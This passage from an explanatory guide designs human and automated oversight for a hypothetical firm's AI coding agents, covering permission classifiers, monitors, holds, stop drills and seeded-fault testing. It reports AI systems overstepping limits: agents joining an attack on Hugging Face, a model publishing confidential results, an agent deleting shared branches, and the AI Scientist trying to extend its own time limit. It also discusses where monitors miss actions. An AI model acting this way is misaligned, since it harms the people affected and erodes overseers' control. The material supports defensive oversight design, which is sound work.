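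How quickly people must respond may matter too. Many faults in a power plant develop slowly enough for a crew to work out again what is happening, whereas participants in an experiment may have to respond within seconds. The effect may also depend on what people do with the attention that automation frees. Bainbridge describes one study in which manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

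A less reassuring explanation for Jamieson and Skraaning's result is that the study missed a real effect. It may have included too few crews, since professional crews are hard to recruit in large numbers, or its failures may have been too easy to handle. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could run the same realistic scenarios with experienced and newly trained crews, and with slow and fast failures. If experience protects the crews, the trade-off should appear among the new operators. That would be bad news for an organisation whose future overseers will learn the job on an automated system.

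Designers can't wait for researchers to settle this, but they can work out how much the trade-off would matter in their own system. Suppose that automating a decision prevents 10 errors a year in normal operation, but raises the share of automation failures that people miss from 30% to 50%. With *F* failures a year, the change adds 0.2 × *F* errors. If all errors are equally bad, automating the decision is worthwhile as long as

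0.2 × *F* < 10

or, in other words, as long as there are fewer than 50 failures a year. If an error during a failure is five times as bad as a routine one, the limit drops to 10. The 30% and 50% have to come from trials in which the automation actually fails, because performance in normal operation reveals nothing about them.

### What each aid leaves to the person

Designers can support intervention in six main ways. Each leaves a different job to the person.

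| Aid | What the machine does | What the person still has to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold | Pauses a risky action | Understand the case and decide | Waiting does harm, or held cases pile up |
| Limits on permitted actions | Blocks actions outside set bounds | Set the bounds and judge exceptions | The harm occurs within the bounds |
| Fallback to a safe state | Stops or stabilises the system | Find the cause and decide when to resume | No safe state exists, or stopping leaves work half finished |
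| Prepared options | Presents possible responses with the evidence | Choose one, or see that none fits | The right response is missing, or she accepts the first one unread |
| Recovery tools | Reverse or repair completed actions | Notice the harm and decide what to restore | The action is irreversible |
| Scheduled practice | Supplies cases or a simulator | Take over and do the whole task | The real failure is unlike anything she has practised |

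Holding actions for human review makes sense when they are rare, serious and able to wait. If the payment system held all of its 100,000 weekly actions, overseers would fall behind or approve them without reading them. The company could instead hold only large payments to new recipients and use limits for the rest.

Limits cap the damage that can happen before anyone responds. If the system can make 200 payments a minute of up to $500 each, a fault could send out 300 payments totaling $150,000 during the 90 seconds that the overseer needs. The $500 limit on each payment does not prevent this, since every payment is within it. A limit of $5,000 on the total for any ten minutes would reduce the possible loss during those 90 seconds to $5,000, but it would sometimes delay honest customers on a busy day.

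Designers need to think about a safe state as carefully as the system's normal operation. If they cut the power to the payment system, money might leave one account without reaching another. A safer fallback would finish or reverse any payment already under way and accept no new ones. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely. Bainbridge therefore distinguished processes that a machine can simply shut down from those that someone or something must stabilise.

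Prepared options shorten deciding, which took only 15 of the 90 seconds in the payment example. A summary of what the customer asked for would save more time, because understanding took 60 seconds. Bainbridge also warned that people respond more slowly and less smoothly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking the problem through. Prepared options are therefore best for familiar problems. For other problems, people need easy access to the underlying records.

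Recovery tools can change the time test by extending the deadline. If the company arranges with other banks to recall any payment within 24 hours, the deadline for preventing permanent loss moves from 40 seconds to a day. The overseer no longer has to act within seconds, although the customer may be without the money until she does. Recovery tools can't undo the disclosure of a medical record once the system has sent it to a stranger, so disclosures of private data need a hold or a limit instead.

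Practice is the only aid in the table that maintains the person's own ability. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, and those who have learned only to follow procedures won't know what to do when no procedure fits. Training should therefore also teach general ways of investigating a problem.

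Operators may want this practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This suggests that an organisation could offer practice as a welcome part of the job, although the managers presumably saw the switching as a discipline problem.

No single aid addresses every weakness. Holding a payment gives an overseer time to intervene but does not restore her skill, and even with practice she cannot react fast enough to stop a failure that takes two seconds. The payment company might therefore combine a total spending limit, a hold on large payments to new recipients, and an hour a week in which overseers handle cases without the system's recommendations.

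### Stopping and resuming

Stopping a system and restarting it are different decisions, even when one button does both. The decision to stop often has to be quick, and weak evidence can justify it. If wrongly stopping a payment costs $20 and letting a fraudulent one through costs $1,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above about 2%. Most stops made at that level of suspicion will be unnecessary, and the overseer should not be blamed for them.

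Many people can have the power to stop the system, because an overseer can see that it should pause without knowing why it is behaving strangely. The system can also stop itself, even faster than a person could, when a limit is exceeded or a sensor fails.

Before the system resumes, someone has to find out what went wrong, check that the cause is gone, and repair whatever the system left half finished. This takes longer than stopping, but a good safe state removes most of the time pressure. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective when short of time. Automating the stop and leaving people to judge whether to resume therefore gives people the task they are better at.

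Uber's response to the fatal Tempe crash followed this pattern. The company stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed nine months later, after internal and external reviews, with two operators in each car, a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45, and a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

During a long stop, people come under pressure to restart the system because they can see the disruption the stop causes but not the harm it prevents. The organisation should therefore write down in advance who may restart the system and what evidence that person needs. In the payment company, the evidence could be an engineer's account of the cause, a successful test on the cases that triggered the stop, and confirmation that customers' balances are correct. Software can gather the records and run the test. The person who approves the restart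 should not have a bonus that depends on the number of payments processed.

Some stops are too minor to need a person's approval before restarting. If the system pauses because it has lost its network connection, it can check the connection and restart on its own. Asking a person to approve hundreds of such restarts would teach them to press "resume" without reading, and they might do the same when the cause is serious.

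## A worked allocation for overseeing AI agents

A hypothetical firm sells appointment software to clinics and runs 50 AI coding agents. The agents can change the firm's code, use the internet, and access the firm's production systems (the live software and databases that clinics depend on). Each agent completes about four tasks a day, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a search. Its work on one task is called a run. An agent must request permission before doing anything that could affect anything outside its own copy of the code. Each agent makes 200 requests a day, or 10,000 across all 50 agents.

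At present, the developer who assigned the task answers the requests. At 15 seconds each, answering 10,000 requests a day takes about 42 hours, which is more than five people could do in eight hours without a break.

### What the people are there to do

The combined procedure starts with a purpose, which here is to keep the agents from doing harm that the firm cannot undo, such as permanently deleting a clinic's records or sending patients' details to a stranger, and to find out when they work outside their tasks. Ordinary tests can deal with most code changes, because the firm can undo faults like a broken search page in ten minutes.

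Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, derive requirements for overseeing agents partly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Their list overlaps with the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, but they add that a user who gives an agent a goal also hands over the choice of method. An overseer who sees only the finished code cannot judge that choice.

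The firm therefore appoints reviewers, who see the developer's original request, the agent's earlier steps and exactly what the next action would change. They have an average of three minutes per decision, and the system automatically holds the action while they decide. They can refuse an action or stop a run without the developer's consent, and they spend half a day a week writing code to stay in practice.

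Reviewers and developers work in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer. A platform engineer looks for patterns across runs, and a security officer who does not report to the head of development handles compliance.

### Ten functions, allocated twice

The capability column below assigns each function to people or automation, whichever would probably do it better in the firm's present arrangement, where people have 15 seconds per request. A real firm would have to measure which does better.

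| Function | By capability | By role | Reason for the allocation by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting scope | Person | Person | Only people can settle what the firm wants |
| Granting access | Machine | People set a ceiling for each type of task, and the machine grants access below it | The ceiling determines how much harm is possible |
| Watching actions | Machine | Machine | There is too much for people to read |
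| Noticing departures from scope | Machine | Machine, and a reviewer who reads a sample | The machine may not recognise a new kind of fault |
| Holding an action | Machine | Machine | The hold has to come before the action |
| Deciding on a held action | Machine | Reviewer if the action is irreversible, otherwise machine | Someone must judge consent and answer for lasting harm |
| Stopping a run | Machine | Machine, any reviewer or any developer | A needless stop costs little |
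| Restoring the system | Machine | Reviewer chooses what to restore and when to resume, and the machine carries it out | Restoring can destroy good data |
| Reporting an incident | Machine | Machine compiles the record, and the security officer reports | The people involved may play it down |
| Changing the rules | Machine | Machine proposes, and two people approve | The rules govern every other function |

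The methods agree on setting scope, watching actions and holding them, but a scope set in plain language may not be enforceable. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules written for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the agent's built-in controls. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) estimated that 16.6% of the rules had a matching control. Two people independently labelled a sample of 180 items, and their labels supported a much lower figure because the classifier often counted controls that covered only part of a rule. For example, permission patterns cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because they do not inspect file contents. The firm's developers should therefore check which limits the software enforces and treat the others as instructions that an agent might not follow.

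Machines have to do the watching because there is too much for people to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Just reading these at 15 seconds each would take one person more than 290 hours. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

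### Before a run: granting access

The firm's developers have little time to work out which permissions a task needs, so allocating that job by comparing capabilities gives it to software. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that choose permissions for each task. One based on the language model RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and one based on Claude Haiku did so in 11%.

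Up to the point where software handles 84% of tasks without help, some setting of the first classifier completes at least as many tasks as the second classifier and leaves less risk from unnecessary permissions. Only the second can go higher, to between 86% and 90%. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk to accept for fewer interruptions, a judgment that can't be made from error rates.

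When allocating by role, people therefore set the most access an agent can have for each type of task. For instance, an agent that fixes the appearance of a web page never gets access to patient records, whatever the classifier recommends. OpenAI describes similar limits for its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex has to work inside a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

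The firm's agents start 200 tasks a day. If the classifier wrongly withholds a permission in 11% of them, people have to deal with 22 stalled tasks, which takes just over an hour at three minutes each. At 21%, the work would take about two hours.

### During a run: noticing, deciding and stopping

**Noticing.** Software can compare every action with the agent's scope, but a series of acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. For example, it published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that examines the whole run. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides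 whether to let the run continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

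The firm therefore also has reviewers read a sample of requests that the software approved, together with the steps that led to them. The sample may contain a departure that the monitor cannot recognise. It also shows reviewers what ordinary runs look like, which they would not learn from alarms alone.

The two methods differ most over who decides on a held action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and that people who approve so many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags.

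| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, an agent asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) tried to delete branches on the shared server. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

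Like the caseworkers' 99% confirmation rate in the earlier example, the 93% does not measure how well people decide. Software can have a high acceptance rate too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's similar automatic reviewer for Codex approved 713 of 720 requests.

A classifier may well do better than a person who has 15 seconds, though the person might do better with three minutes and the full record. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action, and that it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Whether the person or the classifier does better therefore depends on how much time the allocation gives the person.

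In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. This suggests that the firm can use software to find the serious actions and have a person judge whether the user consented to them.

The firm's software therefore has a sorter, which checks whether the firm could undo an action, and an automatic reviewer, which checks whether the action is dangerous or outside the task. The automatic reviewer can block any action. If it doesn't, reversible actions go ahead, while irreversible ones wait for a human reviewer, who doesn't see the automatic reviewer's result.

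The reviewer can ask the developer who assigned the task what they meant. The developer should not make the decision alone, because they also want the task finished.

Machines react faster than people, so allocating by capability would assign stopping a run to automation. Claude Code's auto mode stops a session and refers it to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Allocating by the requirements of the human role also lets every reviewer and developer at the firm stop a run.

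OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful rule for uncertain cases. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, so an hour could pass before the pause. If the firm's agents work around the clock, each makes about eight permission requests an hour. The firm can use a similar rule for whole runs, but it still needs to hold each irreversible action.

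### After a run: restoring, reporting and changing the rules

Software can restore a database from a backup much faster than a person can repair it, but a fast restoration may do more damage. Suppose an agent corrupts some appointment records at 10:00 and a reviewer notices at 11:30. Restoring the whole database to its state at 10:00 would erase every appointment clinics booked in the 90 minutes since. The reviewer may prefer to restore only the damaged records, and has to ask the clinics which loss would be worse. The software then makes the repair, and the reviewer decides when the agent may resume.

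Reporting is also divided between software and people. Software is better at assembling a complete timeline, and it should open a record whenever someone stops a run, so that nobody can leave an incident out. The developer who assigned the task may have reasons to play down the incident, so the security officer decides how serious it was and whom to inform. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

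Whoever can change the rules can weaken every other safeguard in the table. Passi and Singh describe how the AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran too long. The firm should therefore store its rules where the agents cannot edit them, even though a comparison of capabilities could favour giving the task of changing them to a machine that learns from thousands of past decisions.

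Developers in a hurry are also a risk. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written exceptions broad enough to let the agent run many kinds of program outside its sandbox. At the firm, software may propose a change and list the past decisions it would have altered, but the platform engineer and the security officer must both approve it.

### The daily load

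Suppose 2% of the 10,000 daily requests are irreversible. Deciding on those 200 takes ten hours at three minutes each. A 1% sample of the other 9,800 adds 98 cases and about five hours. The reviewers also handle the stalled tasks and, say, four runs a day that the monitor flags.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on irreversible actions | 200 | 3 | 10.0 |
| Reading the sample | 98 | 3 | 4.9 |
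| Dealing with stalled tasks | 22 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Examining flagged runs | 4 | 15 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **17.0** |

If a reviewer can do six hours of this work in a day, the firm needs three reviewers. Together they have 18 hours, only one more than the work requires. When one of them is ill, the other two have 12 hours, enough for about 35 agents. The firm should switch off the other 15 that day instead of letting the reviewers skip the sample or hurry their decisions.

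If the agents also work at night, about 133 of the 200 irreversible requests arrive during the 16 hours when nobody is reviewing. Reviewing them takes nearly seven hours in total, so three reviewers spend more than two hours each morning clearing the queue. The firm can reduce the wait by using daytime hours for tasks that are likely to need a decision.

The 2% matters more than any other number in the calculation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. That is a share of all actions, including the many that never need permission. In OpenAI's example, agents took 10,000 actions, of which 720 went beyond the sandbox and needed approval. If 80 of the 10,000 (0.8%) were irreversible and all 80 needed approval, 11% of the requests would be for irreversible actions.

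At that rate, deciding on the firm's roughly 1,100 irreversible requests a day would take 56 hours. The figures come from different companies and products, so 11% is not an estimate for this firm, but it is a good reason for the firm to measure its own share before hiring anyone. Once more than 8.3% of requests are irreversible, deciding on them carefully takes longer than clicking through all 10,000.

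The best way to reduce a high share is to make more actions reversible. The firm can keep deleted data for 30 days before erasing it and hold outgoing emails for an hour. Requests to delete data or send emails then no longer need a decision in advance.

### When the sorter misses an irreversible action

If the sorter misses 10% of irreversible actions, 20 of the 200 bypass the human reviewers each day. Suppose 1% of irreversible actions, or two a day, would do serious harm. On average, one harmful action would bypass the human reviewers every five days and reach clinics unless the automatic reviewer blocked it.

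As in the alert queue, a random sample offers almost no protection against isolated harmful actions and is mainly useful for estimating how often the software is wrong. Here the sample would include one of the sorter's misses about every five days, and a harmful miss about every 500 days.

The ceiling on access protects the clinics. The firm can keep the credentials for permanently deleting production data in a separate service that releases them only after a reviewer approves. If the sorter wrongly labels such a deletion as reversible, the deletion fails because the agent has no credentials for it. Suppose such ceilings cover 15 of the 20 missed actions. The other five might include emails to clinics, which agents need to send for their ordinary work. Without the automatic reviewer, one of these would do serious harm about every 20 days.

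The firm could also make the sorter more cautious, but people would have to handle the extra false alarms. The error rates of Anthropic's classifier illustrate this trade-off, although the classifier judges danger and consent rather than reversibility.

| Sorter | Irreversible actions missed, of 200 | Reversible actions held, of 9,800 | Hours of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 10 |
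| Misses 10%, no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Error rates of Anthropic's fast filter | 13 | 833 | 51 |
| Error rates of Anthropic's filter and slower check | 34 | 39 | 10 |

The more cautious setting would catch 21 more irreversible actions a day but take about 41 more hours, nearly as much time as the firm now spends on approvals. Extending the ceilings would probably take less time.

The human reviewers would miss some harmful actions too. With the 10% sorter, they would have to catch 1.8 harmful actions a day. If they missed 30% of these, as volunteers did in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues when targets were equally rare, 0.54 a day would go ahead, more than the 0.2 that the sorter lets through.

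An automatic reviewer that missed 17% of harmful actions, like Anthropic's classifier, would let through only 0.31 of the 1.8 a day. On these figures, it is more accurate than the human reviewers, so comparing capabilities would leave the decision to the machine. The firm does better by using both. The automatic reviewer blocks the harmful actions it recognises and passes the other 0.31 a day to the human reviewers. Suppose they miss half of these, because harmful actions are now even rarer in their queue. About 0.15 a day then go ahead, half as many as with the machine alone.

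That benefit depends on people catching actions that the automatic reviewer missed. The firm can test whether they do by planting faults that the reviewer has already failed to recognise.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

Anthropic's data suggest that users voluntarily move away from approving every action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.

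The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions keep a task on course but do not show that users would notice a harmful action. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

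Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter requirements. Still, the firm's 42 hours of hurried approvals support the argument against requiring approval for every action. The proposed alternative needs an exception for irreversible actions, because intervening is too late once the agent has sent the patient's record.

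The findings may also apply less well outside programming. Developers can test code before releasing it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

Since that study, Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already set another default. Anthropic's documentation extends this to all interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists some exceptions that still start with manual approval, including a configuration for US health-privacy rules. If a firm never discusses who should approve actions, a classifier may therefore already be approving them.

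OpenAI's automatic reviewer leaves even fewer decisions to people than the invented firm does. In the example by Trębacz and colleagues, it denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. At that rate, the firm's 10,000 daily requests would produce about 42 questions, which would take two hours to answer instead of ten.

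The other eight hours let people decide whether to allow each irreversible action that the sorter identifies. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. For a firm that stores patients' records, the extra time is probably worth spending, provided the human reviewers catch some of what the software misses.

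Monitoring whole runs requires much less of people. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 runs, or roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to people for review. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. OpenAI also claims that the monitor flagged every interaction that its employees reported separately. This comparison is a useful check, but it cannot detect problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

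The computing cost is larger. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, although this varies widely between tasks. If the invented firm spends $50,000 a month on running its agents, similar monitoring would add about $10,000. The firm should include this and the three reviewers' salaries in the cost of its 50 agents, and compare that total with what the agents save.

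## Testing the allocation and revising it

An allocation that looks sensible function by function can still add up to a job people cannot do. The software firm's reviewers have an average of 17 hours of work a day and 18 hours to do it in. If cases arrive independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 54 minutes, and the reviewers run out of time on about 13% of days. A faulty update that affects many agents at once would make the worst days worse. The firm therefore has to test the whole arrangement, and retest it when conditions change.

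### Eight things to measure

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, in *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, propose measures for eight problems that an allocation can have. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, Johnson explains how to take them by analysing a design on paper, simulating it or observing real work. The table applies the measures to the firm. Its warning signs are only suggestions, because acceptable limits depend on the system.

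| Problem | What to measure | Warning sign at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The number of actions, the time they take, and how long demand exceeds what a person can handle | Reviewers end the day with held actions unread |
| Unstable work | The share of actions that the person could not predict | Urgent alerts regularly replace the planned sample reading |
| Responsibility without authority | Functions that a machine performs while a person answers for the result, and the checking this creates | A reviewer answers for deletions she cannot stop |
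| Incoherent assignments | The share of functions that belong wholly to one person or machine | Two people each think the other is handling an alert |
| Interruptions by automation | How often automation breaks into a procedure | Reviewers often have to restart a decision after an alert |
| Operating limits | How long automation works in conditions it cannot handle | The sorter classifies actions by a tool that nobody tested it on |
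| Restricted adaptation | Whether the person can work differently when time is short | Stopping a run takes as many steps as an ordinary decision |
| Overall performance | The results that the system exists to achieve | Harmful actions reach clinics |

Any one of these measures can be misleading on its own. The firm's capability-based allocation scores 100% for coherence because it assigns each of the ten functions wholly to either people or machines. The role-based allocation scores 30% because only setting scope, watching actions and holding them belong wholly to one side. But if the firm's staff are responsible for all ten functions, the capability-based allocation has machines alone performing nine of them, compared with two in the role-based allocation.

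The coherence score also depends on how the designer divides the work into tasks. Splitting "changing the rules" into "proposing rules" and "approving rules" would raise the role-based score without changing anyone's job. Johnson acknowledges this and recommends using the score only to compare allocations within the same model. Pritchett and colleagues advise designers to examine all the measures together, because improving one may worsen another.

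### What the flight-deck simulations found

Johnson reports 360 simulated flights of a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. They compared four allocations:

- **Highly automated:** the automation received air traffic control's instructions directly and managed the flight path.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot received the instructions and programmed them into the automation.
- **Mixed:** the pilot set the altitude and speed, and the automation followed the route.
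- **Mostly manual:** the pilot set the heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot held them.

The pilots were also computer models, which differed in how far ahead they planned and how many tasks they could handle at once. Some flights were routine, while others included late permission to descend, a change of route or an unexpected tailwind.

| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
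|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with almost no limit on simultaneous tasks | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions assigned wholly to the pilot or the automation | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions that the automation performed and the pilot answered for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions of the pilot's procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The mixed allocation created the most work because the pilot had to both operate the controls and monitor the automation. The highly automated allocation required 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the flights varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in the total time those actions took was not significant either. Automation changed the kind of work more clearly than the amount, since most of the pilot's remaining work was monitoring.

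When the modelled pilots had too much to do, they dropped monitoring first. The two more automated allocations lost the most monitoring, although they also made the pilot responsible for the most functions performed by the automation. The researchers had built these priorities into the model, so the result doesn't show how real pilots behave. Designers can still check whether their own overseers stop monitoring when they are busy.

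No allocation was best in every situation. When permission to descend came late, the two more automated allocations broke more of the altitude and speed restrictions along the route, and the time the aircraft spent more than 400 feet off its planned descent path was 43% to 49% longer. They did better in the tailwind because the automation constantly corrected the flight path. These differences largely cancelled out across all the flights. Engine thrust and time to landing did not differ clearly between the allocations either, so a designer who looked only at average performance would have missed the weaknesses of each.

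The late-descent result also depended on the assumption that pilots would not notice the automation's programmed limit on how fast it could descend. Real pilots might notice the limit and override it, unlike the modelled pilots. Johnson recommends comparing the results with simulations that involve people and with real flights.

### Walk-throughs and simulation

An organisation can start with cheap tests on paper and finish with tests in live work. Similarly, Price and Pulliam check an early design by reasoning about what people can do, then try the design out once a mock-up or prototype exists.

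In a walk-through, the people who will do the work go through past incidents step by step and explain what they would see, who would act and how long it would take. At the software firm, the group should include reviewers, a developer, the platform engineer and the security officer. If nobody can say who would tell a clinic about a deleted record, the firm has found a gap before it causes harm.

A documentation template by Gaube and colleagues can help the group avoid leaving out a role. It has three parts:

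1. **The task:** its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use the system or are affected by it, and the organisation's rules.
2. **The oversight:** its purpose, the technology that supports it, the overseers' skills and authority, and how the organisation coordinates them.
3. **The process:** how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

Each part has four entries. Users complete the second and third parts once each for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 entries.

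The most revealing entries may be those in which users must describe how the monitoring tools could fail and what risks the oversight itself could create. The firm might write that its logs sometimes arrive late, or that held actions pile up overnight and reviewers are tempted to rush through them in the morning.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it clarified responsibilities and brought out risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. Detailed answers required people who knew the work, the technology and AI governance. These trials suggest that the template is usable, but its developers ran them and did not test whether it reduces harm.

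*Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation*, the companion to the paper on the eight measures, points out that many important features of an allocation may appear only in simulation or real operation, especially when people and automation depend closely on each other. To find what tests on paper may miss, the firm can replay a recorded day of requests to its reviewers at the original pace, without letting any action reach a clinic. It can then repeat the day with one reviewer absent, the sorter out of service, or two dangerous runs at once.

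The firm should also replay the same day under the capability-based allocation, in which the machine decides on every action. If the reviewers do not reduce harm even in the replay, the firm has little reason to expect them to do so in live work.

### Seeded faults in live work

Seeded faults can measure how many harmful actions the reviewers miss, as well as helping to keep them attentive. If a reviewer misses a share *p* of faults, her chance of catching *n* in a row is

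(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that a reviewer who misses 5% of faults catches 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it is lower for a reviewer who misses more. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 faults the chance would be 5.1%, just too high for that confidence level.

The test needs more faults if the firm wants a stricter limit or is willing to allow some misses:

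| Faults missed | Faults needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The firm has to decide in advance how many faults to use and how many misses to permit. If it keeps testing until a reviewer catches 59 faults in a row, even a poor reviewer will eventually pass.

A good reviewer can also fail. Someone who misses only 2% of faults has a 30% chance of catching all 59, so one miss doesn't prove that she is unsuitable. Serious problems show up much sooner, because a reviewer who misses 30% of faults has less than a 3% chance of catching ten in a row.

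If the three reviewers share the 59 faults and miss none, the result supports a claim only about their average miss rate. Each reviewer has seen only about 20 faults, and catching all 20 is compatible with an individual miss rate of up to 14%. At three faults a day, the shared test takes 20 working days and adds about nine minutes of reviewing a day.

The choice of faults matters as much as the number. If the firm inserts only faults that the automatic reviewer has failed to block, the test measures only what the human reviewers add. To test the whole arrangement, the firm should also insert some faults before the sorter, because placing a fault directly in the reviewers' queue doesn't show whether the sorter would have let it bypass them. The result applies only to faults similar to those in the test. It may also apply only while the firm keeps inserting faults, since reviewers could become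 less attentive when it stops.

### Stop drills and overrides

A stop drill checks whether an order to stop a run stops it. The firm can start a harmless test run, raise an alert without telling the reviewers in advance, and measure the time from the alert to the agent's last action. It should then check that the agent's credentials no longer work, that no change is left half finished, and that nobody restarts the run without the required evidence. Some drills should happen at night, and some should have the developer argue against stopping.

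Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. By the same calculation as before, 20 successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The firm therefore still needs limits on what its agents can do, in case a stop fails.

The firm can also review overrides, the cases in which a reviewer refuses an action that the software would have allowed. As with the caseworkers who confirmed 99% of fraud flags, a low override rate does not show how carefully a reviewer decides. Suppose a reviewer refuses 5 of every 1,000 actions, an override rate of 0.5%. If only those 5 were harmful, both she and the system are doing well. But her rate would be the same if 50 were harmful and she approved 45 of them.

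Seeded faults can tell these situations apart because they measure the share of harmful actions that she catches. If she rarely refuses a harmless action, then

share of actions that are harmful ≈ override rate ÷ share of harmful actions caught

An override rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 10% imply that about 5% of the actions are harmful. With a catch rate of 100%, the same override rate implies 0.5%.

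Comparing reviewers can also help, but it takes time. Each reviewer decides on about 67 actions a day. If a reviewer's colleagues refuse 0.5% of similar actions and she is just as careful, she has a 19% chance of refusing none in a week and about a 0.1% chance of refusing none in four weeks. If she has refused none after four weeks, the firm should find out why.

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The firm should therefore also check how long decisions take and whether reviewers open the evidence. A second reviewer can decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision. The sample should include approvals, because reviewing only refusals can reveal needless interventions but not harmful actions that the first reviewer approved.

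### Evidence about the methods

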